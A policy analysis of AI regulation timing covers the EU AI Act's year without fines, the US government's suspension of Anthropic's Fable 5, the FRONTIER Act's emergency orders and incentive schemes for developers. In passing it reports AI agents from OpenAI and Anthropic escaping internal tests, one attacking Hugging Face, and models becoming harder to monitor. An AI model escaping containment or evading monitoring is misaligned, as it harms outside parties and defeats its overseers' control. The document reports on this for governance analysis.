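The companies answered the August questions about safety, and in November the AI Office was still analysing the replies, Virkkunen said in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about the summer's incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

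Virkkunen's explanation for the second round shows how the reporting duty works in practice. She said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, a problem that fines would not fix.

By early December the Commission was planning to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly before the end of the month, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They said the decision might slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

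If the investigations go ahead, the first dispute may be about whether the AI Act applies, because it has exemptions for research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure of the developer's risk assessment. Nobody had to settle this question during the year of dialogue, because the Commission could not open a case that would force an answer.

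Another difficulty is that the Hugging Face attack happened about two weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. The duties already applied, but OpenAI could argue that a regulator may not punish conduct that predates its power to punish. The Commission could avoid this argument by investigating what the company did after 2 August. If it does not, the case will help to decide whether a regulator can later punish breaches committed during a grace period.

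### The case for a year without fines

Regulators and developers both have things to learn at the start of a new regime, and developers may speak more freely when an admission cannot lead directly to a fine. A developer that is unsure whether its tests are adequate can show them to the AI Office and ask. If fines were possible from the first day, its lawyers might advise it to say as little as it could. This benefit depends on officials not using what they hear in the first year as evidence in the second, and a cautious company might doubt that they will hold to that.

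The AI Office also needed the time to fill its posts. The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who can alert the office to dangerous models, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. In August 2025 the office would have struggled to defend a fine in court, and losing its first case could have weakened the law for years.

Companies also had a fair complaint about timing, because the code of practice was still unfinished a month before the deadline. In July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the main duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems by two years, arguing that the rules were still unclear and overlapped with other laws. The Commission refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models, although the EU later postponed those for high-risk systems.

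The year without fines was in effect a compromise between what the companies wanted and immediate enforcement, although the EU had written it into the law well before they complained. The companies had time to adjust, and the Commission still received notifications and incident reports. Under a two-year pause, the Act would not have required developers to report the July incidents, and the Commission might have had to learn about all of them from the press.

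### The case against it

A company that ignores its duties during the grace period saves money that its law-abiding competitors spend. The hypothetical company in the earlier example, with a turnover of €20 billion, would save €30 million by skipping safety tests. If nobody can ever punish a breach committed in the first year, the company keeps the whole sum and can wait to start testing until the day fines begin.

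The legislature can change this without ending the grace period, by allowing later fines for earlier breaches. The invented regulator had about an 11 percent chance of catching a violation and making a fine stick. Suppose the chance is half as great for an old breach, because records are missing and staff have moved on. With a maximum fine of €600 million, the expected penalty is:

0.056 × €600 million ≈ €34 million

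That is slightly more than the company saved, so skipping the tests no longer saves it money. If the fine were likely to be well below the maximum, skipping them still would. A legislature that wants a grace period without rewarding delay should therefore state in the law that fines can cover violations during that period, and require companies to keep records from the day the duties start.

Weak habits are harder to measure than savings, but the training-data summaries are a likely example. Publishing a summary was among the easiest duties to meet, since the Commission had supplied a template. Yet Euractiv found that many developers had published only a sketchy summary or none. A year after the duty began, the AI Office still had to follow up with about 20 companies. Some of them may have had only older, exempt models, or may have doubted that the law covered them. The number of breaches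 is therefore probably lower, but compliance was still poor for such a simple duty.

The same risk applies to testing by outside experts, where a bad habit could do more harm. Virkkunen told TVN24 that, along with its requests for information, the Commission had sent companies guidance on how to carry out such evaluations. By then the duty to evaluate had applied for a year, and developers had settled on their own methods. A company that has built a testing programme around a weak method will resist changing it and can fairly say that nobody objected earlier.

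Campaigners have focused on what happens after the grace period. Shortly before enforcement began, SaferAI and other organisations called on the Commission's leaders in a letter to use their new powers. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She said it might begin with cyber risks but should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible accident yet.

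By Touzet's timetable, the tone will be set by early February 2027. Four months in, the Commission had sent two rounds of questions and was reportedly preparing two investigations. Critics of the AI Office might have expected a team of its size to move more slowly. But both investigations would follow incidents that had already made headlines, which is the pattern Touzet warned against. In a second open letter, in November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal of models from the market.

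SaferAI's argument is persuasive for the largest developers, which have had the regulator's individual attention for a year and can't reasonably claim to be confused about the rules. It is weaker for small companies that may have learned only in August that the rules applied to them. The AI Office can treat the two groups differently without a change to the law, and its choice of recipients in August suggests it already does.

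### How much is known about compliance

Outsiders can see who signed the code and who published a training-data summary. They know roughly how many companies received formal questions and what the questions were about. They also know that at least two developers reported serious incidents and that the Commission found the reports too incomplete to give it an overall view.

They cannot see the full safety frameworks, the model reports, or what anyone said in the dialogues. The Commission says most of the leading companies are implementing the code, but it has an interest in the code's success and based that statement on information the companies supplied. The November letter similarly criticizes the most demanding duties for relying on developers' own declarations. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as training compute and evaluation results.

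The Commission does not plan to audit the content of the public training-data summaries, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from the scientific panel. A company could publish a summary that looks complete but omits its most controversial source, and the AI Office would probably find out only if an employee or a copyright holder complained.

No one can say how much the year without fines contributed to the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code in full and were in contact with the Commission, yet their agents escaped. The dialogue may have been too soft, the companies may have followed an inadequate code, or the tests may have been hard to contain under any rules. Similar incidents under stricter enforcement would help to separate these explanations, but no country was enforcing stricter rules at the time.

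Over the next year, the Commission could easily publish how many developers have filed a safety framework, how many serious incidents they reported and how quickly, without naming any developer. Legislators elsewhere could then see whether reporting improved once fines became possible, which is the main thing they would want to know before copying the European timetable.

### California, New York and South Korea

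Other governments have arranged the same dates differently.

| Law | Duties begin | Fines possible from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
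| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | At least a year later | Ministry of Science and ICT |

California did not give developers a grace period between the start of their duties and the start of penalties. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and three months later large frontier developers had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state could start quickly because the law mainly required documents and left enforcement to an attorney general who already had lawyers and experience suing companies.

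New York delayed the duties themselves, and penalties will be available as soon as they take effect. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amended law starts on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, while the attorney general will bring cases. Companies get a year to prepare, and none of them gains an advantage by ignoring duties that others are already meeting. However, the state receives no reports under the law during that year, so an incident like the Hugging Face attack would have triggered a duty to report in Europe but not in New York.

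South Korea's arrangement looks most like the EU's, with duties first and fines later, but the ministry announced the delay as a matter of policy and said it would last at least a year. The maximum fine is also much lower, at 30 million won (about $20,000), so a large developer has little reason to care whether the grace period has ended. The open end date matters more to smaller Korean companies. It lets the ministry wait until its guidance is ready, but a company that expects another extension has a reason to put off complying.

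## Using powers before the criteria exist: the United States in 2026

The European Union wrote its rules for developers first and gave its regulator the power to punish violations a year later. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government forced a company to take two AI models off the market before officials had finished any test for deciding which models were too dangerous to release. No federal law requires developers to get approval for a release, but many observers describe the American system as de facto licensing, meaning that firms need government approval in practice.

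### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

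Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model. People often described this as a 30-day review before public release, but the order does not define trusted partners or limit how long a model can stay with them, so the public could wait much longer. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would slow innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

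Section 3(c) of the order bars any reading of section 3 that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. A department with statutory authority to stop a release could therefore still do so, and the developer could not rely on section 3(c) to sue.

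A more favourable article in Just Security argued that the order was creating the government benchmark that a binding regime would need to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. On that view, it made sense for the agencies to learn to measure models before anyone made the reviews compulsory. Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted without waiting for the benchmark.

### Nineteen days without Fable

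Anthropic's Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses of its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a way around the safeguards.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

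On 26 June, the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations, according to the intelligence firm Stratfor. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, though *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the date as 30 June. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides had negotiated these terms in private, and the Atlantic Council notes that the terms gave other companies no clear guidance.

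OpenAI agreed to limit a release without receiving a letter. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would start with a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the hold on GPT-5.6 that officials were starting to treat the whole industry this way rather than singling out Anthropic.

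### How an export licence becomes a release licence

The Commerce Department regulates exports of sensitive goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can privately "inform" a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

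The law also counts some transfers inside the United States as exports. For example, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in California is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A licence requirement can therefore cover a company's foreign customers and staff wherever they are.

Legally, Americans could still use Fable without a licence. But a company that serves millions of people over the internet and cannot tell which of them are foreign can comply only by cutting off everyone. It then has to wait until the department grants a licence or withdraws the letter, and the department can ask for concessions in return. This let the department use its power over exports to control a model's release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials intended this result, since they had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.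 *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The legal basis was weak in places. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

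It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department's own earlier rules treated cloud computing as a service outside export control and did not count "potential access" to technology as a release. The department's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could use Fable's answers for distillation. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could be controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a hacking tool, and he considers the legal theory at least plausible. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

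A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, and Fable was available again eight days later. When officials use an emergency power for only a few weeks, the restriction is likely to end before a court rules, so the power can escape judicial review in practice even if its legal basis is doubtful.

### The case for a fast stop

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case, as reported by Rozenshtein. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, which he compared to making a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a senior official who told Politico that export controls were a last resort after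 hours of "begging". Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

If that account is right, waiting for the rules would have been reckless, because the benchmark was not due for another 50 days and an attacker might need only one evening. Nobody can undo an attack that shuts down a hospital, but Anthropic could bring Fable back after nineteen days. The company also had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and the government could not have published a full demonstration without teaching attackers the method.

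Several critics of the letter accept much of this. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

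The facts behind the restrictions are harder to accept on trust. Anthropic said the demonstration consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. The IAPP reported that nearly 80 security specialists had signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions, and the Atlantic Council later put the number at more than 100. If Anthropic was right, the restrictions took a useful tool from defenders while doing little to hinder attackers.

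Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the government has not published its evidence. Officials reportedly had no plans in mid-June to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the danger. But they held back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, so they were probably not acting only on a grudge against Anthropic. Even if Sacks was right about everything, his argument justifies a quick stop while officials investigate, but not keeping the criteria secret once they exist.

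### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not release the document or the measures officials would use in testing, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would see the details, according to an article quoting a fellow of the AI Now Institute.

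On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for the documents. The group reached an agreement with the administration that month. Around the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

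In the meantime, the administration turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September the White House presented another executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president spoke of working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord is 308 words long. Companies that sign it agree to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that the accord was no substitute for law.

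The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met six of the companies. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps may improve the companies' own controls, but a developer could not learn from them what test result would lead the government to hold back its next model.

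### What critics object to

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, had argued from the start that the June order would create an involuntary approval system. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June by FAI, the think tank where he works, he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. If he was right, publishing the government's documents in June would not have helped, because officials had not yet decided what they would require.

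Without a known standard, a developer can spend heavily on safeguards and still lose its product, so it may do better to spend the money on good relations with officials. The first of the Just Security articles notes that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. The August framework may have resolved Ball's complaint for the companies that can read it, but a new entrant that has never seen it has no more guidance than Anthropic had in June.

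The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is mainly concerned about secrecy and favouritism. It suggests that the administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or clear a company in which the president's family had invested while blocking its rival. The centre presents both as hypotheticals and has no evidence that either has happened. Its stronger evidence is the government's treatment of Anthropic. In February, the Department of Defense designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June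 letter, which made it harder to believe that the letter was only about security. Secrecy also hurts the government, because officials who had acted on good evidence would have no way to show it.

Adam Conner, who wrote the centre's article, returned to the subject in October in the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether developers under it can still share models with foreign governments. The last question has practical consequences for safety. Before launching Fable, Anthropic had let both the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute test its safeguards. If the framework prevents such sharing, both governments lose a second opinion, and a developer could also get into difficulty with the EU's AI Office, which can now demand access to models on the European market.

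"De facto licensing" fairly describes June and July. Anthropic rejected a request and lost its product within hours, and the next company asked agreed. But two models held back in one summer, both over hacking abilities, are weak evidence of a permanent system. "Licensing" may also be too generous a word, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the conditions, submit evidence, expect an answer by some date and appeal against a refusal, and neither developer had these protections.

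### Stopping a release and judging one

A government needs little capacity to stop a model, as the June letter shows. Within hours, one department had removed a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use. Deciding whether the product should be removed would have required skilled evaluators, an agreed test and a threshold. The bureau that sent the letter does not mainly evaluate models. CAISI does evaluate them but cannot restrict them, and by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which helped design the framework, had lost a third of its staff.

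A government that can stop models but cannot assess how dangerous they are has to act on tips. In June, the tip reportedly came from a company with a large financial stake in the developer. Such a government also cannot say with confidence whether rival models are just as dangerous. Lifting an order takes as much judgement as imposing one, because someone has to decide that the problem has been fixed or was never serious.

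Combining the two jobs creates another problem, because a developer that gives the government early access to a model also provides evidence for restricting that model. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can trigger enforcement. The council proposes that CAISI conduct the reviews, that the Commerce Department's export bureau restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI, and that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

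A power to stop releases also needs different timing for open-weight models. Officials could wait until Fable was on sale because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. The government therefore has to judge an open-weight model before release or accept that a stop will come too late.

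### Testing the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would put this power into statute. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be involved in one of a few ways, such as giving help with a cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available.

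The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for every order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million for one violation lasting all 45 days of a provisional order, and wilful violations would be crimes.

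These rules would not have slowed the government down in Fable's case. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too close. Anthropic would have learned the basis for the order and what it had to do to end it. The rules would also have provided a way to settle the main factual dispute. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things without a trick, Fable arguably offered nothing that was not already publicly available, and the Secretary would have had to prove otherwise.

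But Fable was offline for only nineteen days, so one provisional order would have covered the whole episode, and the Secretary would never have had to make the written finding that is meant to be the main safeguard. A drafter could fix this by requiring a short written finding within, say, ten days of a provisional order, and by barring a second provisional order on the same facts. The Atlantic Council would go further. It would require officials to find broad, continuing harm before issuing any order and to notify Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days. That would protect developers better, but officials might spend a day or more drafting the finding while an attack was under way.

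The bill leaves other ways to hold back a model. Section 8 would be the only means for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but a future Secretary could argue that the grounds cited in the June letter, military-intelligence uses and emerging technology, are different. To close this gap, Congress would have to say that export controls cannot be used to withdraw a model from Americans. Section 8 also would not apply to a request like the one OpenAI accepted, because a company that agrees to wait has received no order to challenge. But a company could refuse such a request more safely if it knew that the government would have to defend an order at a hearing. Like the rest of the bill, section 8 would not cover dangerous models below the compute threshold.

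The time limits assume that somebody can examine a model that quickly. In the invented regulator, a proper review takes 48 person-weeks, and about 20 people are available for reviews in any week. Forty-five days is 6.4 weeks:

48 ÷ 6.4 = 7.5

The regulator would need eight people on the case to finish before the provisional order expired, assuming they could divide the work without losing time. That would leave 12 people for ordinary reviews, enough for two six-person teams instead of three. Under the 30-day window in the June executive order, the same review would need 12 people. The regulator could do only one such review at a time, so if two emergencies came in the same month, it could still stop both models on the first day but could not finish both reviews within 30 days.

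## Deciding when firms receive benefits

Officials who cannot yet check on or punish a developer may still be able to persuade it to accept oversight by offering protection from lawsuits, faster permits for a power plant or access to advanced chips. The timing of these benefits matters because a company that already has them loses less by breaking the agreement.

Requiring the oversight by law is simpler, because companies cannot decline a legal duty and so need no reward for joining. By June 2026, Anthropic was calling for binding tests before release; two years earlier, it had argued for developing a testing system through experimentation, according to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Rewards may still be needed, partly because mandates lack votes. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that American politicians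 who reject new burdens on AI companies may still support tax credits for safety research or preference in government purchasing. He adds that such rewards could fund the research officials need before they can write good mandates.

### Three orders of exchange

If the state hands over the benefit first, almost any firm will join, but afterwards the state can rely only on its ordinary penalties, and a regulator without enforcement capacity has few of those. Sometimes the benefit has to come first, since a developer cannot install security measures in a data centre that it has no permit to build. The risk is that the firm later does less than it promised. Arbel notes that OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its safety team and later gave the team only 1 to 2 percent. OpenAI had received nothing in return for that pledge, but a firm that has already collected its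 whole benefit is in much the same position, because the state has nothing left to withhold.

If firms must comply before they receive benefits, the state keeps its leverage, but firms risk complying and getting nothing in return. Suppose compliance costs a firm $20 million a year for three years, after which it receives a reward worth $300 million. The firm spends $60 million before it receives anything, so joining makes sense only if it thinks the chance of receiving the reward is above 20 percent (60 ÷ 300). For a reward of $80 million, the chance would have to be above 75 percent. Firms have reason to doubt such promises when a new government can cancel them. Delay also reduces the value of some benefits. A power connection that arrives three years late is worth little to a company whose rivals have been training models in the meantime.

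A company usually claims a tax credit after it has spent the money, but an official still has to judge whether the spending was really on safety. Arbel calls this difficulty the most serious objection to research subsidies, since many safety measures also track a model's general ability. He replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. That addresses diversion, but a company could also claim the credit, without any scheme, for work it would have done anyway.

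Voluntary rewards also tend to attract the firms that least need correcting. Worksites in a voluntary safety programme run by the US workplace regulator have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, and Arbel cites this as evidence that recognition works. Some of the gap probably existed before the worksites joined, because safe worksites qualify most easily. The AI developer that most worries officials may decline the offer.

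The state can also release the benefit in instalments and check the firm between them. The firm gets some of the benefit early, and the state holds some back until the last instalment. This requires repeated checks and a benefit that officials can divide. Money is easy to divide, and protection from lawsuits can be granted a year at a time, but a building permit or the preemption of state laws usually has to be granted all at once.

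### How far instalments help

The deterrence condition for fines, described earlier, needs one more term when a benefit is at stake. A firm complies if:

c ≤ p(F + V)

The new term, V, is the value of the benefit the firm has yet to receive, and c is the yearly cost of complying. As before, p is the chance of being caught and F is the fine. Suppose a firm has c = $20 million, p = 0.1 and F = $50 million. The duty lasts three years, and the whole benefit is worth $300 million.

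If the state pays the 300 at once, V is zero from then on. The firm then expects to lose 0.1 × 50 = 5 by violating, less than the 20 it saves, so it violates. The table shows what happens if the state instead pays 100 at the start of each year.

| Latest instalment | Benefit still to come | Expected loss from violating | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 0.1 × 250 = 25 | Complies |
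| Second | 100 | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | Violates |
| Third | 0 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Violates |

The instalments secure only one year of compliance out of three. The state could secure the second year as well, without spending more, by paying 100, 50 and 150. The firm complies as long as F + V is at least 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200, which requires at least 150 of the benefit to be outstanding. Under this schedule, exactly 150 is still outstanding after the second instalment.

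No way of dividing the money secures compliance in the third year, because nothing is left to withhold after the last payment. The prospect of a renewal worth at least 150 would secure it, and so would a power to take money back. If officials could recover the full 300 from a firm they caught, its expected loss would be 0.1 × 350 = 35. Recovering half would be just enough.

Everything on the right-hand side is multiplied by p. If p is 5 percent, the firm would violate even after the first instalment, when its expected loss would be 12.5. If p is zero, no fine or benefit of any size makes a difference. A legislature therefore can't substitute instalments for inspection, but instalments can make inspection more effective because the agency can insist on a check before each payment.

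In the earlier example, a review by the hypothetical regulator uncovered a violation half the time. If a review came before every instalment, the firm in its second year would have a 50% chance of losing the next 100, an expected loss of 50 before any fine. The regulator could fully review each developer once a year, which would take more than half its review time.

The formula also assumes that officials will cut off a firm they catch. Officials who have promoted a company as a national champion might well fail to do so half the time. The remaining benefits would then count for half as much. After the first of the three equal instalments, the expected loss would fall to 0.1 × (50 + 100) = 15, and the firm would violate straight away.

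### Protection from lawsuits for certified developers

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the government's 2026 model reviews, had earlier designed an exchange that relies on private inspectors. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
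2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security. A developer that wants to take part chooses a body and shows that it meets them.
3. The developer receives a certificate. From then on, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models cannot sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers injury and damage.
4. The private body audits the developer once a year and can end its protection if it stops complying.
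5. The commission audits the private bodies in turn. If it revokes a negligent body's licence, every developer which that body certified loses its protection.

The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from an internal test and attacks outsiders. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack.

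The timing fits the calculation well. A developer has to meet the standards before it gets any protection, and the protection then continues for as long as it keeps the certificate. The developer therefore always has future protection to lose.

The weak point is p, because developers choose who inspects them and may prefer a lax body. Ball relies on the collective penalty to prevent this. A careful company has reason to avoid a lax body because it could lose its own protection after a disaster at another of the body's clients. But the threat becomes less credible as more companies use the same body. If eight of the hypothetical regulator's ten developers shared one, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and the commission might be unwilling to do that. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct.

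A deeper objection is that Ball would limit lawsuits, one of the few checks on developers that already exist, in exchange for inspections by bodies that nobody has created yet. He replies that tort law is a poor way to regulate AI because few cases reach trial, only about half of the compensation reaches victims, and judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards. He also compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable for fraud committed over the phone, but this comparison is less convincing for a model that can plan the fraud itself.

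A smaller benefit would leave victims better off. Ball suggests the protection could stop at a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Another option is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. He expects this would not be enough to persuade some companies to join.

California's attempt at a similar exchange ended with inspectors but no reward for developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version of the bill as offering civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. A later version offered only the presumption of reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The presumption applied if the model was certified when the injury happened, so a developer that later lost its certificate would have kept the presumption for earlier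 injuries. The bill stalled in 2025. In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), a co-founder of Fathom, which sponsored the bill and where Ball had been a fellow, said that a new version would change the type of legal protection.

The bill became law in September 2026, and its official digest does not mention legal protection for developers. According to CalMatters, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to take its first steps on selecting and regulating verifiers. Other states have also moved cautiously. Fathom (2026) reported that Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026 and that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot.

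California's order lets legislators find out whether the verifiers are any good before they ask courts to rely on their certificates. But until courts do, a developer's main reason to seek verification will be its reputation. Ball thinks that could be worth a lot when selling to businesses in regulated industries. If he is wrong, the verifiers will have few clients to practise on, and by 2028 legislators may know little more about the verifiers' quality than they do now.

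### Faster power in return for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed a different trade in early 2025. The federal government would create "special compute zones" for data centres that use at least 5 gigawatts of power, about 50 times as much as the largest AI clusters of the time. It would speed up environmental reviews and help finance power plants. It could also use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to have orders for turbines and transformers filled first. In return, companies would have to protect their models and equipment against the most capable attackers, such as hackers working for the Chinese state.

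IFP argues that competition leads companies to spend too little on security. A developer that invests enough to stop a foreign intelligence agency may fall behind rivals that don't, but the whole country suffers if someone steals a powerful model. Faster access to electricity would make up for the cost. Ball, who opposes most controls on computing inside the United States, called this kind of trade "eminently achievable".

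The offer is valuable because it gets companies power sooner. By IFP's figures, a data centre built with Nvidia's H100 chips costs about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year working life. The electricity costs about $552 per chip a year. A company with 100,000 of these chips idle for a year while it waited for power would lose about $1.1 billion, roughly 20 times what the electricity would have cost.

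Faster construction is also hard to grant in stages. A company receives its permits and much of its financing before the data centre opens, but it must keep intruders out for as long as the centre runs. The plan therefore gives companies most of the benefit first, and the state cannot take back the years it has saved them. It could threaten to close an insecure site, but a government that had rushed to build a 5-gigawatt cluster for national security would be reluctant to switch it off.

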